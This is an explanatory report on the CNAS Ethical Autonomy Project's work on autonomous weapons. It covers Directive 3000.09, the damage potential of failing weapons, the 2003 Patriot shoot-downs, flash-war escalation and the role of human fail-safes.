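# The CNAS Ethical Autonomy Project on autonomous weapons, escalation and strategic stability

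## What was the Ethical Autonomy Project, and why did it study stability?

The Ethical Autonomy Project was a research programme on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank in Washington. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has specifically chosen. CNAS announced the project in October 2014, and the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation funded it. Its researchers studied the legal and moral questions that most people were then asking about such weapons, as well as the less common question of whether they could make war between states more likely, even when no government wanted it.

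Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote most of the project's papers. Scharre, a fellow at CNAS, had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz taught political science at the University of Pennsylvania and held an adjunct post at CNAS. In *New CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons*, Waxman (2014), a Columbia law professor who had held senior government posts, recommended watching the programme closely because CNAS's leaders and fellows had such strong links to the Defense Department. The authors knew in detail how armed forces already used automation, and they were less inclined than campaigners to see a ban as the obvious answer. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views in the papers are their writers' own.

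The plan was for a series of working papers and then a final report in late 2015. After a short brief for UN delegates in November 2014, four papers came out:

- February 2015: Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out what autonomy means, how weapons already used it and what would be new about an autonomous weapon.
- March 2015: Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to give a definite sense to a phrase that supporters of a ban had made popular.
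- April 2015: Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, gave diplomats a four-page primer, with a section on stability.
- February 2016: Scharre, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, examined what could happen when an autonomous weapon fails.

### Three kinds of human control

The project began with definitions because people were using "autonomy" to mean at least three different things: how much control a person has over a machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. Scharre and Horowitz compared a toaster with a mine, which both use simple switches and run without human intervention, but only the mine's task raises concern. They focused on the task of selecting and engaging specific targets, and classified weapons by the role a person plays in it.

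A destroyer's air defences, consisting of a radar, a computer and a battery of missiles, can illustrate the whole range. In semi-autonomous operation, the radar detects an approaching aircraft, an officer decides to shoot it down, and the missile steers itself to that aircraft. The officer is "in the loop" because no missile launches without the officer's decision.

If the officer switches the system to automatic, the computer launches a missile at anything that meets criteria people wrote beforehand, such as a fast, low object heading for the ship. The officer watches a screen and can shut the system down. This is supervised operation, with a person "on the loop". If the same battery is on an uncrewed vessel and the enemy has jammed the radio link, nobody can watch it or stop it, so it is fully autonomous and the person is "out of the loop". The missiles and the software could be identical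 throughout. The supervised and fully autonomous versions both count as autonomous weapons because no person picked the target.

Examples of every kind already existed in 2015. Germany's Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. It was semi-autonomous because the submarine's crew had found the ship and aimed at it. The American Aegis and Patriot air defence systems have supervised modes, and Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such systems or were developing them. Their example of a fully autonomous weapon was the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it detects one. It was the only loitering munition (a weapon that circles an area looking for targets) they found in service.

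Two points in this account bear on stability. First, militaries use supervised modes where a person would be too slow to approve each shot, so the operator may also be too slow to prevent a wrong one. Scharre and Horowitz conceded that the operator may only be able to stop the system from firing again. Second, they stressed that armed forces had so far used such systems narrowly, to defend crewed vehicles and bases against missiles, rockets and aircraft, with operators close enough to intervene manually.

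The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons also depends partly on how people use them. Some air-to-air missiles fly to a point in space and only then switch on a seeker, which looks for anything that fits its parameters. Scharre and Horowitz still called these semi-autonomous because pilots time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view. That seems reasonable, but it means that a rival could not tell from the hardware alone which category the missile belonged to. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

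### Directive 3000.09

Few governments had any policy on autonomous weapons when the project started. The United States had Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Scharre had helped to draft. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it on 21 November 2012. Its stated purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that the operators did not intend to hit. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the causes of failure that the drafters had in mind included human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

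The directive required designers to ensure that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases, could go through the ordinary approval process. Senior officials had to approve most other autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

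It is hard to say how much this restrained anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials could waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps the review discouraged people from proposing one. A March 2023 article in Lawfare gives some support to the second explanation, describing department leaders who saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems.

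The Pentagon replaced the 2012 text in January 2023. Horowitz, by then its director of emerging capabilities policy, led the revision, so each of the project's two main authors has shaped a version of the policy. He told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported. The document grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense found that the additions were mostly ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, with no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

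A larger change to the directive may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the aim was to keep pace with rapidly evolving AI. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public report of a new text, which would leave the 2023 version in force.

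Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target for initial operations is October 2027.

### Strategic stability and crisis stability

Directive 3000.09 deals with failures in one country's weapons, while stability concerns how such weapons affect relations between armed rivals. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little reason to strike first or to build up arms against each other. Crisis stability, one part of this, means that neither side feels pressed to attack first once a confrontation has begun.

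Suppose two navies face each other near a disputed island, and each fleet carries enough anti-ship missiles to cripple the other in a single salvo. If both admirals believe that whoever fires second will have few ships left to fire with, both have a reason to shoot early. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting even more dangerous. The crisis is unstable even though neither government wants a war. If both fleets had defences that would stop most of a salvo, firing first would gain much less, and the admirals could wait while diplomats talked.

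Autonomous weapons could make this standoff more or less stable. Automatic defences can steady it by reacting to a salvo faster than any crew. But if one fleet deploys armed uncrewed boats that open fire under rules written months earlier, shooting could begin over a patrol craft that strayed too close. A conflict that grows this way, without any leader deciding that it should, is called unintended escalation.

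The other half of strategic stability, the build-up of arms, depends partly on why states want autonomous weapons. CNAS's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), a commentary from the week of the UN meeting that April, gave three reasons: speed, the need to operate where radio links work badly or not at all, and the belief that an adversary might obtain such weapons. Suspicion alone is enough for the third, and when the commentary appeared, no government had publicly said that it was building autonomous weapons.

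### What the project added to the debate

In 2014 the public debate about autonomous weapons was mostly about the laws of war and harm to civilians. More than 50 non-governmental organisations had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a ban. States first discussed the weapons together in Geneva in May 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. (The project's launch description misdates this meeting to May 2013, but its later papers give the correct year.) A major theme of the meeting was "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must keep some real control over each use of force.

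Horowitz and Scharre found two schools of thought behind the phrase. Some people saw it as a design principle for making sure that weapons could comply with existing law. Others wanted a new legal requirement, so that a weapon without such control would be unlawful even if it complied with every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem the new requirement would solve, and identified three concerns in the literature. The first was that nobody might be accountable for a malfunction, the second was moral responsibility for killing, and the third was controllability, which went beyond the legal debate. Militaries generally do not want weapons they cannot control, they wrote, but the desire for an advantage, or the fear of falling behind, could lead them to accept more risk. The result might be a weapon that is legal when it works but very dangerous when it fails, because a single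 failure could cause it to engage many wrong targets.

A lawyer reviewing a weapon asks whether soldiers can use it lawfully. Even if the weapon passes, the review provides little information about how often it will fail or how a foreign government would interpret a failure during a standoff.

The April 2015 primer raised that second problem with diplomats. Scharre and colleagues observed that discussion so far had dealt largely with the conduct of war and humanitarian concerns. They called these important and added proliferation and crisis stability. Their central claim was that complex autonomous systems can behave unexpectedly when they interact in the real world, and that in a crisis this "could potentially lead to unwanted or unintended escalation". As an example, they cited the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which automated trading had helped to cause.

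They also thought crisis dynamics might suffer most where states fear that an adversary will try to deny them situational awareness. The primer does not explain why, but a government that expects to lose its sensors and radio links early in a war has a reason to hand more decisions to machines in advance.

The primer does not treat all autonomy as dangerous. It argues that automated air and missile defences could strengthen stability by reducing the incentive to attack and strengthening deterrence, much as in the example of the two navies. This is plausible for defences that protect ships and bases from a first strike, but it does not hold for every defence. Nuclear strategists have long worried that a state with good enough defences might be more willing to strike first, since it would only have to stop whatever weapons the victim had left. The primer does not discuss this, though it does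 say that effects could vary between types of weapon and that states should study the differences.

As a remedy they suggested "human circuit breakers", named after the automatic halts that regulators introduced after the crash to stop runaway trading. States could build in comparable fail-safes to limit the consequences when autonomous systems behave unexpectedly. The analogy is weak because an exchange can suspend trading for everybody at once, whereas a navy can halt only its own weapons, which would be risky while the other side's are still firing. Speed is also a problem, as Scharre and Horowitz had conceded two months earlier, because a person may not intervene until after the first mistake.

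The primer ended by proposing that states follow the April talks with a more focused examination of stability, perhaps in a working group. In 2016 states did agree to form a Group of Governmental Experts, but its subject was autonomous weapons in general. The primer's stability section offered little evidence, with about a page of bullet points and one example from outside warfare, but it raised a question for the delegates that the legal debate had mostly passed over. At the next UN meeting, in April 2016, the project made a more definite demand. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) accepted that people need not supervise every weapon in real time, since they do not do so for cruise missiles, but held that autonomy must have bounds so that a failure does not become a catastrophe.

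## Why could a failing autonomous weapon do more damage than one a person controls?

Two months before that statement, Scharre (2016) explained in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* how a single failure could become a catastrophe. He left legal and moral questions aside and assumed an autonomous weapon that works properly and lawfully most of the time. He compared its failures with those of a similar semi-autonomous weapon. He argued that an autonomous weapon could fail less often than a person does and still be more dangerous, because each failure can do more harm before anyone stops it.

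### Damage potential

Risk in this framework combines the probability that a weapon fails with the consequences if it does. A weapon fails when it behaves in a way its operator did not intend, whether because of a software bug, an enemy hacker or a situation nobody planned for. Scharre measured the consequences by "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct or stop it.

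The damage a failing weapon can do depends partly on its task. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only radars. The damage also depends on how long the failure goes uncorrected, which varies with the kind of human control. An operator in the loop can withhold the next approval, while one on the loop has to notice the problem, understand it and intervene as the weapon keeps firing. With a fully autonomous weapon, the operator may be unable to correct the failure until the mission ends. How much harm the weapon can do before the failure is corrected depends on how fast it engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach.

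Suppose a faulty drone carries six missiles and fires one at a wrong target every ten minutes. If an operator shuts it down after 15 minutes, it will have made one or two wrong attacks. If nobody can shut it down, it will make six. If 50 such drones run the same software and the same conditions trigger the fault in all of them, they could make 300.

The last step matters most for large forces. Scharre pointed out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas identical machines share their flaws. In one of his examples, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific, and all their onboard computer systems shut down because of an interaction that testing had missed. That failure did not involve a weapon. Identical weapons will fail together only if they meet the same triggering conditions,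 so 300 is an upper limit. But an enemy who finds the flaw can try to create those conditions everywhere at once.

### Four weapons that attack radars

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compared four weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting software. The American HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, and the Harpy loitering munition both exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that would fire missiles at radars and return to base.

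| Weapon | What selects the radar | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before anyone can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | Software | Over 2.5 hours | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A person, by radio | Long enough to search a wide area | One per approval |
| Fully autonomous drone | Software | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

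If the shared software started to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, a HARM could hit one only if the object was in its seeker's narrow view during the missile's short flight. A Harpy with the same fault would search for more than 30 times as long and over a much wider area, so it would be more likely to find something to hit by mistake. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, and its operators can stop launching more, but they may not be able to recall those already in the air.

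The semi-autonomous drone also searches a wide area, but it sends target data, perhaps with an image, to a controller who approves each strike. If one missile goes astray, the controller can refuse the next request. The fully autonomous drone doesn't wait for approval, so it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, over a range of perhaps thousands of miles.

A pilot who fires a HARM has a particular radar in mind and can consider whether it stands beside a block of flats, while the crew launching a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars in the search area is acceptable in general.

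Reusability creates a further problem, even when the software identifies every target correctly. A Harpy does not come back, so nobody sends one on patrol, and launching it is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone can patrol before any fighting has begun. Suppose a government sends a fully autonomous drone along a disputed border during a crisis, and the other side switches on an air defence radar. The drone is designed to attack such radars, which would be legitimate targets in a war, so it fires. A programmer's rule would then, in effect, determine whether hostilities start.

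Scharre accepted that states might refuse to send such drones out armed and activated in peacetime. But he thought it entirely plausible that they would send them out that way when tension was high, because a drone puts no pilot at risk, reacts quickly and can defend itself if the enemy jams its radio link. A government could reduce the danger by keeping the weapons locked until a person unlocks them remotely. That would work only while the link lasted, and a government that feared losing the link might unlock them early.

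### Normal accidents and the Patriot

Scharre doubted that engineers could make failures rare enough for their potential damage to matter much less. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which concerns systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody can fully map, and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can react. According to the theory, serious accidents in such systems may be rare, but they are inevitable over enough time.

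Perrow's standard case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal led to the loss of two cooling pumps. The emergency supply did not work because somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover another valve that had stuck open. They were present and trying to help throughout, but could not correct the problems because they did not understand them.

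Software makes complete testing even harder. Scharre cited estimates that rigorous testing can sometimes reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at the lowest rate its code would contain about 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but testers cannot know in advance which ones could cause harm.

His military example is the US Army's Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves also failed, a weakness the Army had seen in many exercises. The battery was in semi-autonomous mode, so the shot needed a person's approval, and the operator gave it.

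Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that they could not fire without a further step. On 2 April a Patriot unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), a later paper in the CNAS series, an officer at the battalion command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at any valid threat. A launcher fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

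Accounts differ on how the Patriot came to fire on the F-18. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, the system misclassified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile and fired automatically after the operator's order. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, which CNA published five months later, Lewis (2018) writes that the operator approved the engagement. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's review of the incidents, agrees with the earlier CNA account that the launch was automatic. If so, the Patriot was acting as a supervised autonomous weapon when it hit the F-18, although Scharre described people as "in the loop" both times.

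The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way. Hawley had argued since the system's development that this mode was too brittle for the crowded airspace lower down, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it. Patriot units then used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became confident in it. In 1992, Hawley warned against relying on it, without success.

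### Small error rates and many encounters

Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. The rate was far lower relative to the number of opportunities for error. The invasion involved 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

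Scharre used that estimate to show how a reassuring test result can mislead. Suppose testers find that a weapon wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in 1 encounter out of 10,000. A minister who hears that it is 99.99 per cent safe may well approve it. The expected number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of encounters:

- 1 million encounters × 1/10,000 = 100 errors
- 3 million encounters × 1/10,000 = 300 errors

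The arithmetic is right, but the error rate is only an illustration. Two shoot-downs in a few million encounters suggest that the real Patriot erred about once in a million, roughly a hundredth of the illustrative rate. The calculation also assumes that nobody withdraws the weapon after the first few mistakes, though a person in control might.

The true rate is also hard to know beforehand. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent, realistic trials without an error. Judgement is a poor substitute for such testing. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers had put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

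### A person as the fail-safe

As a remedy, Scharre proposed keeping a person in the process wherever possible, even if the machine could do the job alone. He distinguished three roles that people play when they use a weapon: operating it, judging whether an attack is justified, and acting as a fail-safe who stops it when something goes wrong. Automation can take over much of the operating while people keep the other two roles.

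An American officer did all three over Serbia in April 1999, while steering a missile by its camera towards a suspected radar. Seconds before impact, the picture showed what looked like a church steeple, and the officer turned the missile into an empty field. C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at US bases, is a more automated example. Its computer tracks the incoming rounds and marks the sky around friendly aircraft as off limits, but the system fires only after a person has checked the target and pressed a button. That check makes the system less tightly coupled, since one wrong shot does not automatically lead to another.

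This works only if the person has enough time, which defence against a large salvo may not allow, and a connection to the weapon. For uncrewed vehicles that lose their radio link, Scharre described three possible designs:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that people approved beforehand, and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
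- **Fail-deadly:** it may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

He thought the fail-deadly design might be warranted, but was less convinced that forces needed autonomous weapons for attack. Militaries could instead use short-range, jam-resistant links to a crewed aircraft nearby, whose pilot would approve the strikes. Jamming a fail-safe drone protects any target that nobody has yet approved, while jamming a fail-deadly one removes the last human check on its attacks. A rival that knew about the fail-deadly design might therefore hesitate to jam the drone, but one that did not know could accidentally cause it to attack without approval.

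### Does the remedy work?

People took part in both Patriot incidents, which makes them awkward evidence for the value of human control. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. The general who asked for the review described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and few people stay alert under those conditions.

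*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also argued that teams of people and machines would not be a sufficient safeguard by themselves. Automation can increase the operator's mental workload, and added safety features can make a system harder to understand. The F-18 shoot-down is an example. Commanders had added standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado, and the officer misjudged what ending it would do.

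Scharre had already considered this difficulty in his own report, and argued that the people involved had limited the damage, though they had not prevented it. The conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, and batteries had repeatedly "shot down" friendly aircraft in training. If nobody had been able to stop the system, it might have gone on killing friendly pilots. This inference is reasonable, though it concerns something that did not happen. It also suggests that the most useful people were the commanders who could change how every battery operated, since the individual operator had only moments to question what the screen showed.

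Others dispute that such accidents are inevitable. Some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents by studying every near miss. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a safety programme. Scharre noted that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under that programme, but he doubted that many countries could hold all their autonomous weapons to the same standard. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents back to procurement, because soldiers can comment on software only when it is too late to redesign it. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a fix. The Tornado case also supports this view, since the Army knew that its identification system worked badly. Better procurement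 would make failures less likely, but it would not reduce the damage a weapon could do once it had failed.

### CNA's objection

Lewis argued in August 2018 that the risks people usually cite are low in practice. He examined fears that AI will destroy humanity, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He wrote that some of these fears assume a human-like general intelligence, which he then considered distant, and that others overlook the commanders, rules and planning that surround any use of force.

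This hardly affects the argument about damage potential, which he did not discuss and which does not assume that the weapon has general intelligence. The risks he considers real include the lack of a human operator to override problems and lost communications that could let mistakes escalate between states.

The earlier CNA report is a stronger challenge because it casts doubt on how well people perform. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties in the main combat phase in Iraq in 2003. Near Nasiriyah, American A-10 pilots who had heard that no friendly forces were in the area attacked a company of US Marines at least eight times in about 20 minutes, killing at least ten. People controlled each attack, yet the error continued until somebody recognised it.

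CNA would instead spread human control over the whole process of choosing targets. Before the F-18 was lost, for instance, planners could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force moved important checks to earlier stages and caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions. These are good reasons not to rely only on the person at the trigger, but they do not show that removing that person is safe, since early planning cannot stop a weapon that has already begun to fail.

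### Autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026

The most established autonomous weapons are still defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. Their crews are close enough to switch them off by hand, which is not the case for any of the four radar-attacking weapons. The Harpy remains the clearest example of a weapon that searches for its own targets.

The war in Ukraine involves large numbers of cheap attack drones. With many of them, a pilot picks out a vehicle on a video screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. These drones resemble the HARM because a person has chosen the target. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets using AI. If that is accurate, the V2U is closer to the Harpy. Its task is harder than the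 Harpy's, though, because a military lorry can look much like a civilian one, while a radar broadcasts a distinctive signal.

In 2025 the US Air Force began flying two prototype combat drones, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which are meant to accompany crewed fighters. People are supposed to authorise their use of weapons, so they resemble the hypothetical semi-autonomous drone. It is much harder to tell whether any country has fielded the fully autonomous, reusable kind, because the only difference might be a software setting that an outside observer cannot see.

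## How could autonomous weapons start or widen a war that nobody intended?

A country that cannot see how a rival has set its weapons' software cannot predict what those weapons will do when they encounter other machines. Scharre's 2016 report ends with this problem, warning that hacking or unexpected interactions between autonomous systems could cause a "flash war", in which a conflict quickly spirals out of human control. Beyond the damage a failing weapon could do itself, another country's weapons may respond to its mistake and provoke further responses.

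Scharre had used the phrase "flash war" a month earlier in *Autonomous Weapons Fears and the Davos World Economic Forum* (2016), where he wrote that automated trading had contributed to several sudden stock market crashes and that a war of the same kind would be disastrous. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he connected flash war with a "battlefield singularity", an idea from Chinese military academics in which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. The same year, he devoted one part of *Army of None*, a book for general readers, to flash war. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he still put the idea as a question, and he thought that large-scale war at machine speed might be 30 or 40 years away.

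### The arms race in speed

The argument starts with competition. If a fight is fast enough, a military that needs an officer to approve every shot will lose to one that does not, so both sides can adopt autonomous weapons even if they dislike the idea. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" that made bad decisions faster than people could make good ones. His answer in March 2016, quoted in Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), was that Washington would delegate lethal authority only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber warfare, but might have to reconsider if a rival was more willing to delegate. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre discuss this as an "arms race in speed", though they think talk of a general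 AI arms race is overblown because military spending on AI was still fairly modest.

The two sides' software then interacts. Each side will have kept its software secret, because a rival who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that experience will not solve this problem, because both sides will keep replacing their systems and the lessons from one pair may not apply to the next.

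Altmann and Sauer, who both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, imagine two drone swarms close together during a severe political crisis. Their designers have programmed them to evade or counter-attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame could trigger one swarm to attack. The other would then respond to a real attack, and several exchanges might follow before any officer understood what was happening.

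Very simple software can produce such a loop. Altmann and Sauer recount that in April 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. If one program always charges 30 per cent more than its rival and the other always undercuts by 1 per cent, each round multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99, or about 1.29, so a $100 book passes $23 million after 49 rounds. Each rule is sensible on its own. Similarly, if one fleet's weapons answer every attack with somewhat more force and the other's reply in kind, the violence grows with each exchange, whereas it dies away if both reply with a little less. Neither navy can calculate which will happen, because each knows only its own rule.

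### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. US regulators traced the start of the fall to an automated program that took 20 minutes to make a very large sale that would normally take several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, reacted to the sale and pushed prices down further.

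Others soon disputed that account. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market with his own algorithms, and a senior official at another US regulator said he was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. Independent researchers found several causes. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

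If manipulation played a part in the crash, a third party might provoke two countries' weapons in a similar way, by feeding one of them the signal that makes it fire. Investigators were still arguing about the crash five years later, but a government would have to interpret a clash at sea within hours, mostly from its own sensors, while the other side had strong reasons to lie.

The circuit breakers that regulators introduced afterwards contain crashes but don't prevent them. Altmann and Sauer write that existing breakers were already triggered on the day of the crash, and that regulators have improved them since. Scharre reports that a handful trip on an average trading day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. In war, no regulator exists to impose even this limited protection.

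The analogy with a flash crash is less convincing on speed. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI does not change how long a missile takes to fly. A long-range missile might need 20 minutes, and an exchange of salvos might last several hours, which leaves some time for leaders to telephone each other. Cyber attacks, however, have disabled infrastructure in seconds. A flash war in the strict sense is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, or where opposing machines are within a few kilometres of each other.

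### What Petrov added

The usual example of what a person can contribute is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's response to a false alarm during the Cold War. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Soviet doctrine required him to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflected off clouds had set off the alarm.

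Petrov had the same satellite data a computer would have had, but he drew on knowledge from outside the system. He knew that the system was new and that new technology often failed, and he thought nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also checked with the ground radar crews, who saw nothing. He understood the consequences of a mistake, yet he later put the chance that the attack was real at about half. Scharre writes that an automated system would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

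The Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but it would not have helped much. The Americans would hardly have admitted to launching their missiles, so the Soviet leaders could not have relied on a denial. Any government that said an attack by its own autonomous weapons was unintended would have the same difficulty being believed.

The Petrov case is limited evidence for human control. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack, and a more obedient officer might have sent one. Petrov also had minutes to decide, while someone supervising two swarms at close range would have seconds. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that a future Petrov might trust an AI warning system over his own judgement. He cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people with a very reliable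 but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it had missed, and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

### When the weapons work as designed

Horowitz and Scharre argued in the 2021 CNAS report that autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis even without a fault like the one in the Soviet satellites. They reasoned that commanders must write the weapons' rules before a crisis and cannot foresee everything that will happen in it. A ship's captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" by judging the situation on the spot. A weapon applies its rules even when they no longer make sense, so a government that deploys one gives up some of its freedom to choose how it responds.

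Suppose two countries, A and B, both claim a reef and patrol it with armed uncrewed vessels. A's vessels fire warning shots at anything that comes within 1 kilometre. B's vessels hold their course when challenged, since turning away would concede the claim, and fire a missile in response to nearby gunfire. Admirals on both sides have approved these rules, and each set looks defensible by itself.

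B's vessel approaches A's at 30 knots. When it is 1 kilometre away, A's vessel fires across its bow. B's vessel launches a missile, which travels at 250 metres per second and hits four seconds later. Two more of A's vessels, programmed to protect the first, sink B's. The exchange could take less than a minute without any malfunction.

A's rule may have been out of date. Perhaps A's foreign minister had agreed the night before to let B's vessels through to look for a missing fishing crew, and nobody had updated the software. B's government knows only that A fired first. It cannot tell whether A's leaders ordered the shots, a programmer's rule produced them or the vessel malfunctioned, and A would have reason to blame the software in any of these cases. Even an act that harms nobody, such as crossing a border, can raise tensions if the other side takes it for a deliberate signal.

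Autonomous weapons could also make a war hard to end. A government that agrees to a ceasefire may be unable to recall submersibles that work without a radio link. Leys describes a hypothetical war between the United States and China that has destroyed the satellites the Americans need to reach their submersibles. One of the submersibles sinks a Chinese cruiser during the ceasefire, and China walks out of the talks. Leys points out that making peace depends on credible assurances, which a government cannot give if it cannot stop its own weapons.

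Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that human forces have caused the same problems. Governments have often wondered whether a foreign commander was acting on orders, and armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after a treaty had ended the War of 1812, because news of it had not reached them. Autonomous weapons would add the possibility that no person intended the act.

### Can software follow broad guidance now?

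In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance. That premise is out of date, because AI agents built on language models now carry out long tasks from loosely worded instructions. A good model could probably explain sensibly what "don't start a war" requires of a patrol near a reef. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that such a model might also have reasoned as Petrov did. "They might, maybe," Scharre replied, but he questioned how reliably they would do so.

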